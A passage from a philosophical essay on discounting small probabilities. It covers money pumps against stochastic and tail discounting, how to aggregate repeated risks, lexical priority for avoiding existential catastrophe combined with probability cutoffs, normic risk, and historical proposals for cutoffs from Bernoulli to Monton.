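Independence is the principle that if you prefer one prospect to another, you should still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Kosonen uses three prospects to show how both rules violate it. A pays nothing for sure, B is an even gamble between gaining $1 and losing $1,000,000, and C pays $1 for sure. Both rules rank A above B, as any sensible rule would. Now suppose A and B are each mixed with C, so that the choice is between a 2% chance of A and a 2% chance of B, with a 98% chance of C either way.

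| Probability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixed with C | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| B mixed with C | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |

By independence, the mixture with A should still be better. Its expected value is 98 cents, while the mixture with B has an expected loss of about $10,000. But stochastic discounting with a cutoff of 0.02 ignores the million-dollar loss, because its probability is only 0.01. The mixture with B then scores 0.99, for its 99% chance of a dollar, and the mixture with A scores 0.98. Tail discounting with a cutoff of 0.01 also ranks the mixture with B higher, giving it a score of 1 and the mixture with A about 0.99.

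The ranking would stay the same if the loss were a billion dollars or any other amount. It would also stay the same if B had a 95% chance of the loss instead of 50%. The mixture would then have a 1.9% chance of the loss, which stochastic discounting still ignores, and a 98.1% chance of the dollar, which is still better than 98%.

The official from the health programme could face the same reversal when drafting an emergency plan. Suppose the emergency has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the cheapest response would carry a 10⁻⁴ chance of existential catastrophe. At the drafting stage, the added risk is 10⁻¹³, so an official who ignores added risks below 10⁻¹² will put the cheapest response in the plan. If the emergency then happens, the added risk becomes 10⁻⁴, and the official, using the same cutoff, will want to abandon the plan.

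### Paying to avoid a sensible choice

People whose preferences reverse like this are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to them but together leave them worse off for certain. Kosonen adapts one from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. The victim uses stochastic discounting with a cutoff of 0.02 and starts with the mixture of B and C. An event with a 2% probability will determine whether they get B or C.

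At the first node, before the event, a trader offers to exchange the mixture for a version that pays half a cent less in every case and allows no further trades. If the victim declines, they receive C's dollar if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, they reach a second node, where the trader offers to swap B for A free of charge.

The victim reasons backwards from the second node. There they would swap B for A, because they prefer getting nothing to an even chance of losing a million dollars. Declining at the first node therefore means ending up with the mixture of A and C, which scores 0.98. The mixture of B and C scores about 0.985 even after the fee, so they pay the half cent to stop themselves from swapping B away later. Yet by declining both offers they could have kept the mixture of B and C and been half a cent richer whatever happened. If all the stakes were a million times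 larger, the fee would be $5,000.

The victim can avoid this version by counting changes from what they already hold. Compared with the mixture of B and C, the mixture of A and C has a 1% chance of being a million dollars better and a 1% chance of being a dollar worse. Both chances are below the cutoff, so the mixtures tie, and ordinary expected value favours the one with A. But this works only because the victim owns the mixture of B and C at the start. Someone who is merely offered it has a different baseline and, as Kosonen points out, will still pay the fee.

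A defender might say that nobody was cheated, since the free mixture was never available to someone who was going to swap B for A. Kosonen answers that the money pump is a test of preferences. The victim's own preferences made the better plan unavailable, so they can't excuse missing it.

### Resolute choice

Many decision theorists reject independence for other reasons, and they have a standard way to avoid being pumped, called resolute choice. A person adopts the best plan at the start and follows it unless something unexpected happens. The victim would plan to decline both offers and then do so, which saves the fee. But if the 2% event happens, the plan requires them to keep B. They then face an even chance of losing a million dollars, in return for a possible gain of one dollar, when they could avoid any loss. In the other version of B, their chance of the loss is 95%.

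Defenders of resolute choice will reply that following a good plan sometimes means doing things that would be foolish in isolation. That answer can be tolerable when only gains are at stake. Suppose a discounter prefers an even chance of $10 million to $1 million for sure but, with a cutoff of 0.02, prefers a 3% chance of $1 million to a 1.5% chance of $10 million. Being resolute may then mean keeping a sure million instead of taking the gamble they prefer, and Kosonen grants that someone could live with such a result. But no plan seems good enough to justify going through with B.

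Giving up resolute choice doesn't remove the difficulty. If the trader offered at the first node to bind the victim to keep B, the victim would accept, and would rather commit then than wait to learn for free whether the event had happened. Kosonen admits that calling this irrational may beg the question, because it comes close to restating that the mixture with A is better. That is fair, but the discounter still holds that a one-percentage-point improvement in the chance of a dollar is worth a 1% chance of losing any sum.

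People could also choose myopically, taking whatever looks best now without considering what they will do later. A myopic discounter declines the trader's first offer and keeps the half cent. But a trader can run the pump in reverse. The discounter starts with the mixture of A and C, pays to exchange it for the mixture of B and C, and then, if the event happens, swaps B for A. They end up with what they had at the start, minus the fee.

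Myopic discounters will even accept long shots that are offered in stages. In another of Kosonen's cases, the cutoff is just below 1%. The first gamble has a 1% chance of winning $10 and otherwise costs a cent. A winner can then risk the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, and risk that $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million. Each gamble is worth taking when considered alone. Together, they give the player a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, which someone with that cutoff would have ignored if it had been offered all at once.

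Expected value reasoning has problems here too. Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that people with the preferences behind the St. Petersburg paradox violate a version of independence that covers mixtures of infinitely many prospects, and Kosonen notes that such people can also be money-pumped. But exploiting them requires infinitely many possibilities, whereas the discounter loses money after two offers and one chance event.

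### Small risks that add up

Yoaav Isaacs had already raised a different problem in a 2016 reply to Nicholas Smith. Kaczmarek's summary of it in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* is that people who ignore small enough probabilities will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

Someone who ignores small risks can end up taking a large one through repetition. Suppose a button pays one cent per press but has a one in two million chance of killing the person who presses it. A person who ignores probabilities below one in a million will press it. If they judge each press separately, they will never find a reason to stop. Two million presses would earn them $20,000 if they survived, but they would have a 63% chance of dying.

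Nicholas Smith and Monton both replied that people should judge relevantly similar choices together. The choice is then between two million presses and none, and two million presses carry a 63% chance of death, which is far too large to ignore. This solves the button case, but Kosonen observes that it does not solve the money pump, where the victim makes two quite different choices, once each.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill cite a risk of death of about one in a million for every 500 miles of driving, and point out that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seatbelt against that risk. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay defending cutoffs, replies that whether a driver should wear one depends on the distance. The risk for a single mile is about two in a billion. A driver whose cutoff is one in 100 million could ignore that risk at the start of every mile and drive all 500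 miles without a seatbelt, despite agreeing that a 500-mile trip calls for one. The essay recommends adding up the risks and adopting a policy for the total. It puts the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at about one in 100. That seems high given the per-mile figure, since even half a million miles at that rate would carry a risk of only one in 1,000.

But drivers do ignore the risk of a crash in other decisions. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes noticing while cooking that an ingredient is missing and wondering whether to drive to the shops. He would consider the effort and whether the shops were open, but probably not the risk of causing a fatal accident. If he should judge all his car journeys together, it isn't obvious why he may ignore that risk when deciding on this one.

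Expected value can explain both habits without a cutoff. At two in a billion per mile, a four-mile round trip carries an eight-in-a-billion risk of death. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, that risk costs eight cents, which is less than most people would pay for the missing ingredient. Fastening a seat belt takes a second and saves a good part of the eight cents. So the way people ignore small risks in everyday life is weak evidence for a cutoff, since much of it may be a shortcut to the answer a full calculation would give.

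### Trimming whole policies

Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, gives the collective approach an exact form. He starts with a rule much like tail discounting. For a cutoff ε, the rule sets an upper limit that a prospect's value has at most an ε/2 chance of exceeding, and a lower limit that it has at most an ε/2 chance of falling below. It replaces any value beyond a limit with that limit, leaves the outcomes' probabilities unchanged, and then takes the expected value.

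Pruss thinks the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities is that they add up over a long enough run, and he says everyone should give eternal life a non-negligible chance. Someone who lives forever and keeps refusing the same small chance of a gigantic benefit will almost surely miss out on infinite value. He therefore suggests applying the rule to policies instead of single decisions. One chance in a billion is negligible by most standards, but a policy of always accepting it has a 63% chance of yielding the benefit at least once in a billion offers, and trimming won't remove a chance that large.

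This remedy, however, makes the staged choice worse. Suppose we trim 1% from each end of every policy open to the money pump's victim. Declining both offers is then worth a dollar, because trimming raises the million-dollar loss to the level of the other outcomes. Declining the first offer and accepting the swap is worth 98 cents. Keeping B is therefore the best policy, which is the verdict that made resolute choice look so bad. So a discounter has a reason to judge policies as wholes when risks repeat, but a reason not to when an unlikely event comes before a bad gamble.

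Another worry is that a cutoff makes no difference once choices are judged together. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider the larger series a decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value throughout. Over many independent gambles, good and bad luck tend to even out, so the average result is usually close to the expected one.

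The number of gambles needed depends on the odds. In a fable of Kosonen's, Satan visits Pascal every fifty years and offers to toss a coin. Heads brings humanity bliss on an enormous scale, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of torment. Even if Pascal accepts 20 million times, over a billion years, his chance of ever seeing heads is one in a googolplex, a 1 followed by a googol of zeros. A discounter who judged the whole series together would still refuse. Someone who applies a cutoff to whole policies can therefore take seatbelts seriously and still dismiss the mugger, provided the mugger's odds are so long that no realistic number of repetitions would make up for them.

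### Which choices belong together?

The official's health programme added 10⁻¹⁵ to the chance of catastrophe, and the cutoff was 10⁻¹². If the official judges 999 such programmes as a group, the total added risk is below the cutoff and all of them go ahead. With a thousand in the group, the added risk reaches 10⁻¹² and counts. If a catastrophe would mean the loss of 10²⁰ lives, the expected loss is then 100 million lives, while the programmes save one million. The official should therefore reject every programme in the group, even though no single programme has changed.

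Someone has to decide whether the group covers this year's programmes, the official's whole career or everything the department will ever approve. Grouping similar risks doesn't settle this, because dying on a bicycle is no better than dying in a car. Cycling therefore seems to belong in the same total as driving, and by the same reasoning so does every other activity that could kill the same person. But if the group includes everything someone will ever do, almost no ordinary risk stays negligible, and the cutoff no longer lets them ignore the risk of driving to the shops.

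*Some thoughts on fanaticism* notes that Monton never says how to evaluate choices collectively. A reader's comment beneath the essay offers a modest way to limit the group of choices. Someone who decides against a seatbelt today, for reasons that have little to do with today's journey, can expect the same reasons to work tomorrow, so they should count the future risks that today's reasoning would bring about. The group then consists of the person's own foreseeable choices and leaves out most of what other people do. This is sensible advice about habits, but it makes the verdict depend on psychology, because a driver who could reliably skip the belt just once would have no reason to wear it that time.

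In *Against the de minimis principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a cutoff has no place in a theory of how people should decide. Either it tells them to ignore risks they shouldn't ignore, such as someone's certain death, or ordinary people with limited information can't use it. Both faults can arise from how risks are grouped. If a factory's fumes give each of ten billion people one chance in a billion of dying, a regulator who looks at one person at a time may ignore about ten deaths. Adding up the risks corrects the mistake, but for many decisions nobody knows all the other risks that belong in the sum.

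### Cibinel's dilemma

The question of grouping also arises within a single prospect when all its prizes are improbable. The essay on fanaticism considers one answer, which is to merge unlikely outcomes until their combined probability reaches the cutoff and average their values.

Suppose the cutoff is one in a million. A prospect has one chance in 1.5 million of yielding ten million units of value, the same chance of yielding one unit, and otherwise yields nothing. If the two prizes are merged into a single outcome, that outcome has a probability of about 1.3 in a million, which is above the cutoff, and an average value of about five million units. The prospect then scores nearly seven units, so it ranks above one unit for sure. Almost all of that score comes from the ten-million-unit prize, which the discounter meant to ignore.

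The essay's remedy is to merge only prizes of similar size, say within a factor of ten. A prospect with prizes of ten million and nine million, each at one chance in 1.5 million, then scores about 12.7. But if the smaller prize rises to a billion, the two are too far apart to merge, so both are discarded and the score falls to zero. As with naive discounting, a bigger prize has made the prospect worse. The remedy also discards every prize in a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last. The essay concedes this failure but expresses doubt that any theory can evaluate such a lottery sensibly.

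The first merging rule led to a fanatical verdict, which is one side of the dilemma in Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*. The other side is circular preferences, which can arise when a discounter tries to avoid fanaticism by letting the cutoff shift with the context.

Suppose the options are a sure $10, a ticket with a 1% chance of $5,000, and a ticket with a 0.9% chance of $1 million. With a fixed cutoff of 0.95%, the $5,000 ticket is better than the sure $10, which is better than the $1 million ticket. The $5,000 ticket must then also be better than the $1 million ticket, which seems absurd when their chances of winning are so close. A discounter might therefore lower the cutoff just for comparing the two tickets. But then the $1 million ticket is better than the $5,000 ticket, which is better than the sure $10, which is better than the $1 million ticket.

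Lowering the cutoff for all three comparisons removes the circularity, but it ranks the $1 million ticket first. Someone who keeps lowering the cutoff for ever smaller chances of ever larger prizes ends up a fanatic.

Cibinel concludes that unless someone finds a general framework that justifies discounting, we must either accept fanaticism despite its problems or question whether a normative theory of decision is viable. There may be other options, though. Kosonen, who is also critical of discounting, lists putting an upper bound on value and excluding whatever a person knows to be false from expected value calculations. If Pascal knows that the mugger has no magic powers, he can leave them out of the calculation, however many happy days the mugger promises.

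## Does a cutoff rescue a strict priority?

Someone who wants to give strict priority to avoiding catastrophe without refusing every useful act could combine a lexical ranking with a cutoff. They would compare options first by their risk of catastrophe, but ignore risks below the cutoff. The choice of cutoff would matter more than it does in an expected-value calculation, because any risk above it outweighs everything else.

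### Totals and differences

Whether the combination works depends on what the cutoff applies to. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is 1 in 100 if the official turns down the health programme, and the programme adds 10⁻¹⁵. The total chances are then

*P*(refuse) = 0.01 and *P*(accept) = 0.01 + 10⁻¹⁵.

A cutoff on totals, like a rule that ignores only unlikely outcomes, changes neither figure, because both are far above 10⁻¹². The lexical ranking favours the smaller one, so the official must still refuse. A lower background risk wouldn't help unless it was close to 10⁻¹² or below, so a cutoff on totals would let officials save lives only in a world that was already almost perfectly safe.

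A cutoff on differences applies instead to *P*(accept) − *P*(refuse). The background risk cancels out, leaving 10⁻¹⁵, which the cutoff treats as zero. The two options then tie on catastrophe, and the choice depends on the 1,000 lives. So unless the background risk is negligible, only a cutoff on the difference an act makes can restore guidance under a strict priority.

The 10⁻¹⁵ has to be the net difference that accepting the programme makes to the probability of catastrophe. State discounting ignores the states in which an act decides between catastrophe and survival, provided those states are improbable enough. But a health programme changes who meets whom and which children are born, so the world a century later may have little in common with the world there would have been otherwise. In the extreme case, where the two futures are practically independent, the chance that catastrophe happens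 only if the official accepts is about 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. The chance that it happens only if the official refuses is almost exactly the same. Neither chance is negligible, but the difference between them, 10⁻¹⁵, is.

A difference in risk also has to be measured from some baseline. In a footnote on a similar rule, Barrington points out that measuring options against each other produces circular rankings. Suppose the smallest version of the programme saves 1,000 lives and adds no risk, the middle version saves 2,000 and adds 6 × 10⁻¹³, and the largest saves 3,000 and adds 1.2 × 10⁻¹². With a cutoff of 10⁻¹², the middle version is better than the smallest and the largest is better than the middle one, because the extra risk at each step is below the cutoff. But the difference in risk between the largest and the smallest exceeds the cutoff, so the smallest is better than the largest.

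Measuring every option from the baseline of doing nothing removes the circle. The middle version's risk is negligible, the largest version's risk counts in full, and the rule picks the middle version. But the rule then violates stochastic dominance, as in the case of the ticket that paid between $1 and $100. Suppose that, apart from the 1% chance of catastrophe, the future could go in ten trillion equally likely ways, each slightly better than the last. A policy that moves each of these futures up a step, except the best, which it turns into a catastrophe, adds only about 10⁻¹³ to the chance of catastrophe, so the rule adopts it. Yet the policy's only effect on the overall list of possible outcomes is to replace the worst non-catastrophic future with a catastrophe.

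Kosonen explains why a rule that measures gains and losses from a baseline must sometimes go wrong in this way. Hayden Wilkinson showed that anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up either stochastic dominance or separability. Separability is the principle that the ranking of options should not depend on parts of the world that none of them affects. Measuring from a baseline preserves separability because it leaves those parts out of the comparison, so the rule must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

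### A billion permitted acts

Suppose a billion independent acts each add 10⁻¹³ to the chance of catastrophe. Each addition is a tenth of the cutoff, so someone who judges the acts one at a time will allow them all. Together they add

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹³)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻⁴,

which is a hundred million times the cutoff. Eleven of the acts would be enough to exceed it.

Repeated gambles cause trouble for any cutoff, but a strict priority makes the problem much worse. An expected-value maximiser who uses no cutoff and thinks each act is worth its risk will usually think that all billion acts together are worth theirs, because the benefits add up along with the risks. Someone who combines a strict priority with a cutoff has to hold that each act is fine and that no benefit, however large, could justify doing all of them.

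Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this objection against absolute moral prohibitions in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may be a murderer or may have no idea that anyone is below. An absolutist who would shoot a murderer but never an innocent person needs some probability of innocence below which shooting is allowed, say 5%. Suppose there are two skiers on two slopes, each threatening ten people and each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The absolutist should shoot the first and should shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the absolutist shouldn't shoot both. That conflicts with the principle that someone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to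 do both.

Huemer extends the objection to lexical priorities in general, including those that rank some goods above others without prohibiting anything. He objects that under a probability threshold, two actions can each be permissible even though doing both is not. With a threshold of 10⁻¹², for example, this is true of two acts that each add 6 × 10⁻¹³ to the chance of catastrophe, because together they exceed the threshold.

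Absolutists have a decent answer in the case of the skiers. Rights belong to individuals, so if a 4% chance of innocence isn't enough to make shooting one skier wrong, it isn't enough for the other either. The 7.8% is only the chance that at least one of them is innocent. But this answer doesn't carry over to catastrophe, because the billion acts all threaten the same people, and everyone alive bears the combined risk of 10⁻⁴.

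Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach replied to the critics in 2019 without using a cutoff. They kept ordinary expected utility theory and limited the total value that the lesser good can have. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates the idea with headaches. If one headache has a value of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾ and so on, then no number of headaches is as bad as a death with a value of −2. But a small enough chance of a death can be less bad than a headache.

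The same method can be tried on catastrophe. Let a catastrophe have a value of −1, and let the total value of all ordinary benefits stay below 10⁻¹². No benefit can then justify adding 10⁻¹² or more to the risk, but a large enough benefit can justify adding less. Suppose each act adds 10⁻¹³ to the risk and realises half of the ordinary value that remains. The first four acts are then worth 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 times 10⁻¹³, so the first three are worth doing and the fourth isn't. This avoids the result that someone should do each of a billion acts but must not do them all.

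The drawback is that the value of helping someone now depends on how many others have been helped. Martin Smith objects that this places different values on the wellbeing of different people, and Barrington gives an extreme case. Gary runs a charity and will save five million lives by going to work today. He can take his usual car or one that costs a dollar more to drive but removes enough carbon from the air to save one more life. Suppose that a dollar is worth one unit, the first life saved is worth a million, and the total value of saving lives can never exceed five million. After the first life, at most four million units remain for almost five million others, an average of about 0.8 each. The last life is worth far less than that average, so Gary should keep the dollar. A higher ceiling would make the extra life worth more than the dollar in this case, but with any ceiling there is some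 number of lives saved at which the dollar is worth more than saving another.

Lee-Stronach has since returned to the defence in *Morality, Uncertainty*, which separates several kinds of non-consequentialist theory that participants in the debate had conflated, and proves possibility and impossibility results about them.

### Two scales of value

The most developed attempt to make a strict priority usable comes from work on the precautionary principle. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches in 2021, and Daniel Steel and Bartha in 2023, proposed measuring every outcome on two separate scales. As Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets it out, the first scale gives −1 to a catastrophe and 0 to anything else. The second covers ordinary costs and benefits. For an option *A*, the expected values on the two scales are

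EU₁(*A*) = −*P*(catastrophe if *A*)

EU₂(*A*) = the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times the ordinary value of choosing *A* in it.

Option *B* is better than *A* if EU₁(*B*) is higher, or if the options have equal EU₁ and EU₂(*B*) is higher. This rule satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the rule amounts to maxipok with no exceptions.

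Scoring options on two scales works better than treating catastrophe as infinitely bad. Martin Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and one in 100 million. If death has infinite disvalue, any chance of death has infinite expected disvalue. All three medicines then have the same expected value as no treatment, and the doctor may pick any of them or none. On the first of the two scales, the medicines score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor must choose the third.

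Bartha and DesRoches defend the model mainly because it faithfully represents how people reason about precaution in actual cases. They and Steel also argue on practical grounds that, when nobody can estimate the probabilities and stakes well enough for a full calculation, a ranking that puts avoiding catastrophe first may lead to better decisions than invented numbers would. Within the realistic range of possibilities, people may also rank options as if no benefit were large enough to outweigh catastrophe. Stefánsson allows that this could justify using the model even if it is wrong about value, but argues that it faces a theoretical trilemma.

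A strict priority first runs into trouble at the line between catastrophes and everything else. For example, a government early in the Covid-19 pandemic might decide that 10,000 patients needing intensive care would be a catastrophe. All its health experts agree that there would be at most 9,999 without a lockdown, and its economists think the savings from avoiding one would justify that outcome. Then the least reliable expert arrives late and predicts 10,000. Because there is a small chance that he is right, no economic gain could now justify avoiding a lockdown. The one additional patient outweighs any amount of money, although the other 9,999 did not.

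Human extinction has no such borderline, since either somebody survives or nobody does. But existential catastrophe also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and "drastic" is a matter of degree. If losing 80% of the future's value is a catastrophe and losing 79.9% isn't, the extra 0.1 percentage points have the same unlimited importance as the 10,000th patient.

A natural reply is that the line between a tolerable outcome and a catastrophe is vague. One more patient never turns one into the other, just as losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Every policy is then worse than a slightly riskier one that may put one more patient in intensive care but brings in enough money to compensate. Enough of these steps lead to a policy that might cause a clear catastrophe. The lexical ranking puts the first policy above that one, so the government's ranking is circular.

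Alternatively, there may be no fact about which of two neighbouring policies is better at some point in the series. If both are then permissible, the government may still make a series of choices that leads back to the policy it started with. If neither is permissible and those two are the only options, the government has no permissible choice. Stefánsson's three possibilities are therefore that the smallest difference has unlimited importance, that the government may choose in a cycle, or that it is paralysed.

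A probability cutoff lets a strict priority ignore very unlikely catastrophes, and Steel and Bartha note that any practical model leaves out some unlikely events. But the cutoff adds a second line with the same problem as the first, because a small difference in probability can decide whether any benefit could justify the risk. Before the Large Hadron Collider began running in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler and others warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Its operator, CERN, concluded that there was no danger. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead but could not have been justifiably certain that the collider was safe, so a strict priority with no cutoff would have stopped the experiment. With a cutoff, the experiment could have continued while the estimated risk was just below the cutoff. But if a second professor had agreed with Rössler and this had moved the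 estimate just above it, no scientific benefit would have been enough to justify continuing.

To test a vague cutoff, Stefánsson imagines God making a government a series of offers. The first raises national income in return for a negligible chance of extinction. Each later offer brings more money and a slightly higher chance of extinction, and seems better than the one before. Eventually the chance is clearly not negligible, and the first offer is better than the last. The government again faces the choice between cycles and paralysis.

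Any sharp cutoff creates a jump in how an option is evaluated, but under expected value the size of the jump is limited. Crossing a cutoff of 10⁻¹² changes an option's value by 10⁻¹² times the stakes, which is a hundredth of a life if 10¹⁰ lives are at stake and 100 million lives if 10²⁰ are. Under a lexical ranking, no other benefit can make up for the jump. The exact position of the cutoff therefore matters however large the other benefits are, and a cutoff that is only roughly right is much harder to defend.

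Stefánsson allows that the lexical model may still be useful despite these cases. They require unrealistically exact predictions and a long series of options that differ only slightly, and officials with little time and poor data may do better with the model than with a full calculation.

### Below the cutoff

A person who combines a lexical ranking with a cutoff cares enormously about risks just above the cutoff and not at all about risks just below it. Barrington illustrates the indifference to risks below the cutoff with a series of cases. In one, a clinician must never kill a patient but may ignore risks below one in 500,000. One in 100 million doses of a vaccine is deadly. Adding a certain chemical turns the vaccine bright pink and makes it a hundred times more likely to kill. The risk from a pink dose is still only one in a million, so the clinician ranks the two doses equally. A tie-break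 in favor of the safer dose could settle that case, but it wouldn't apply if the patient slightly preferred pink, because the doses would no longer be tied.

The clinician could move the cutoff to one in 50 million, so that the pink vaccine's risk counts but the original vaccine's doesn't. The original is then better than no vaccine, which is better than pink. Next, a blue vaccine arrives with a risk of one in a billion. To rank blue above the original, the clinician has to lower the cutoff again, so that the original's risk counts too. But that makes the original worse than no vaccine. The arrival of blue has reversed the ranking of these two options, even though neither has changed.

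In another case, Gary can drive an ordinary car or one wired so that any crash will launch the world's nuclear weapons. Under a single cutoff for the duty not to kill, he is either allowed to drive both cars or forbidden to drive either. Someone who puts only existential catastrophe first can avoid this result, because a crash in the ordinary car isn't an existential catastrophe and the risk of a crash in the other is far above a cutoff of 10⁻¹². But they will treat a 10⁻¹³ chance of painless extinction the same as a 10⁻¹³ chance of extinction after centuries of torture.

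Ignoring a possibility also distorts other decisions that depend on it. Suppose a man has promised not to play the trumpet while his housemate is home. The chance that the housemate is home tonight is 1 in 365, and the man ignores risks below 1 in 350, so he may play. A friend then offers him two equally good trumpets. The gold one comes with a bet that pays $1 billion if the housemate is home and costs a cent otherwise. If the man ignores the chance that the housemate is home, the bet seems only to lose him a cent. If he counts that chance, he must also count the risk of breaking his promise, and then he isn't permitted to play either trumpet. Setting a separate cutoff for each act doesn't help, because playing the gold trumpet is a single act whose cutoff would have to be above 1 in 365 to permit playing and below it to count the possible winnings.

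Barrington's most extreme result concerns people who give lexical priority to great lives and ignore improbable states. They can end up preferring near-certain hell to near-certain heaven. The same construction works for catastrophe. Suppose the cutoff is 10⁻¹² and two plans have these results:

| | One state with probability 10⁻¹² | One state with probability of about 0.001 | A trillion states with probability 9.99 × 10⁻¹³ each |
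|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | Catastrophe | Flourishing | Flourishing |
| Second plan | Bare survival | Bare survival | Catastrophe, slightly different in each state |

The second plan has a 99.9% chance of ending in catastrophe, but each state in which catastrophe occurs has a probability below the cutoff. Once those states are ignored, only the first plan carries any risk of catastrophe, so the lexical ranking ranks the second plan higher. The states can't be merged on the ground that their outcomes are equally good, because the catastrophes differ slightly.

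Barrington grants that a rule would avoid this result if it applied to a prospect's total probability of the important outcome rather than to separate states. The net-difference cutoff is such a rule, since it compares a total of 0.999 with a total of 10⁻¹². But it doesn't resolve the case of the patient who prefers pink or the case of the billion acts.

### Ignoring the abnormal

Martin Smith thinks a strict priority does require that some risks be ignorable. On his account, a headache matters morally only once people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life. If they first had to rule out every possibility of a death, they would never get to the headache. Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time would never give it any weight, so there is a better reason to ignore some risks than saving time. But Smith thinks it is a mistake to use probability to decide which risks are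 ignorable.

He gives the example of a friend with a headache and 10 million pills, ten of which are poisoned while the rest cure headaches. The cutoff is one in five million. If each poisoned pill would kill one person, grouping equally bad outcomes together gives a one-in-a-million risk, so nobody may give the friend a pill. Now suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on. Each outcome is now different and has only a one-in-10-million chance, which is below the cutoff, so the higher death tolls make it permissible to give the friend a pill.

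Smith's alternative is normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a sound car had a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy, that would need an explanation, such as failed brakes or a sudden blackout. If someone picked a pill at random and it was poisoned, that would need no explanation, whether one pill in ten was poisoned or one in a billion. Each outcome gets a degree of abnormality, starting at zero for normal ones. Smith discards outcomes above some chosen degree, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and ranks options on two scales as before. This method permits people to drive to the pharmacy for a headache but does not permit them to hand over a random pill.

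This also gives Smith an answer to a common argument against lexical priorities. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson observe that many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Smith replies that the two choices differ because being run over on a quiet street would be abnormal, whereas dying in a lottery that has death as one of its possible outcomes would not.

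An extinction caused by a vaccination campaign would need a lot of explanation, so the official could probably start the health programme whatever the background risk. But the official would be forbidden to release a sample picked at random from a quadrillion, one of which would kill everybody, even though the risk is also 10⁻¹⁵.

Under Smith's rule, splitting an outcome into smaller ones no longer excludes it from consideration, because "*X* or *Y*" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If an outcome is normal enough to count, at least one of its parts is too. But for the same reason, the rule never adds risks together. If a billion acts could each cause a catastrophe only through an equally abnormal chain of events, a catastrophe from at least one of them is exactly as abnormal as a catastrophe from a particular one. The rule therefore avoids the conflict between single and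 joint verdicts by allowing all billion, at an added risk of 10⁻⁴. It would also allow a hundred trillion, which would make catastrophe practically certain.

Smith recognises that a very probable outcome can count as abnormal enough to ignore, calls this troubling, and leaves it for future work. He notes that his theory permits people to ignore such outcomes but does not require it, and he suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high. A stricter threshold must count the risk from either all of the hundred trillion acts or none of them. If it is strict enough to count their joint risk, it also counts each act's risk, and a lexical ranking then rules out every act, however much good it would do.

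## Where should the line be drawn, and can any line be justified?

The official's cutoff of 10⁻¹² is only an example, and the people who have seriously proposed cutoffs disagree enormously about the number. The idea of a cutoff is older than the St. Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli's uncle Jakob, a founder of probability theory, called an event morally certain if its probability was so close to one that nobody could perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability was no larger than that difference. Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* quotes Jakob's suggestion that magistrates fix the limit, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000 of certainty, so that judges would have a common reference point and could not favour one side.

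In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon and the French mathematician Condorcet looked for a cutoff in the risks that sensible people already ignore. Bradley Monton instead bases his on the price he would pay for the St. Petersburg game, which is $50 even if each extra dollar were worth as much to him as the last. Each prize that counts adds $1 to the game's expected value, so only the first fifty prizes can count, which puts his cutoff near the chance of 50 tails in a row.

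| Proposed by | Cutoff | Reason | The health programme's 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakob Bernoulli | 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 | Courts need a fixed standard | Ignored |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man has this chance of dying within a day, and reasonable people ignore it | Ignored |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The daily risk of death at 47 exceeds the risk at 37 by this much, and nobody loses sleep over the difference | Ignored |
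| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The St. Petersburg game is worth $50 | Counted |

Buffon's cutoff is more than eleven orders of magnitude higher than Monton's. If a catastrophe would result in the loss of 10²⁰ lives, the official should start the programme under the first three cutoffs and refuse it under the last.

None of the reasons in the table carries over easily to existential risk. Buffon's number is the risk of dying on a single day. Over a year, the same daily risk comes to about 3.6%, which a man of 56 would be foolish to ignore when considering life insurance. He may also disregard the possibility of dying tomorrow because he can do little about it. Moreover, he is ignoring a risk to his own life, whereas a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, with eight billion people alive, means an expected loss of 800,000 lives, even before counting future generations.

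Experiments don't supply a better cutoff. Neugebauer asked people what they would pay for versions of the St. Petersburg game that stopped after different numbers of tosses. Their offers were the same for every version that allowed more than six tails in a row, so Neugebauer concludes that they neglected outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. That cutoff may be sensible for a game played for a few euros, but someone who applied it to their own life would ignore a 1 in 100 chance of being killed.

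### A personal cutoff

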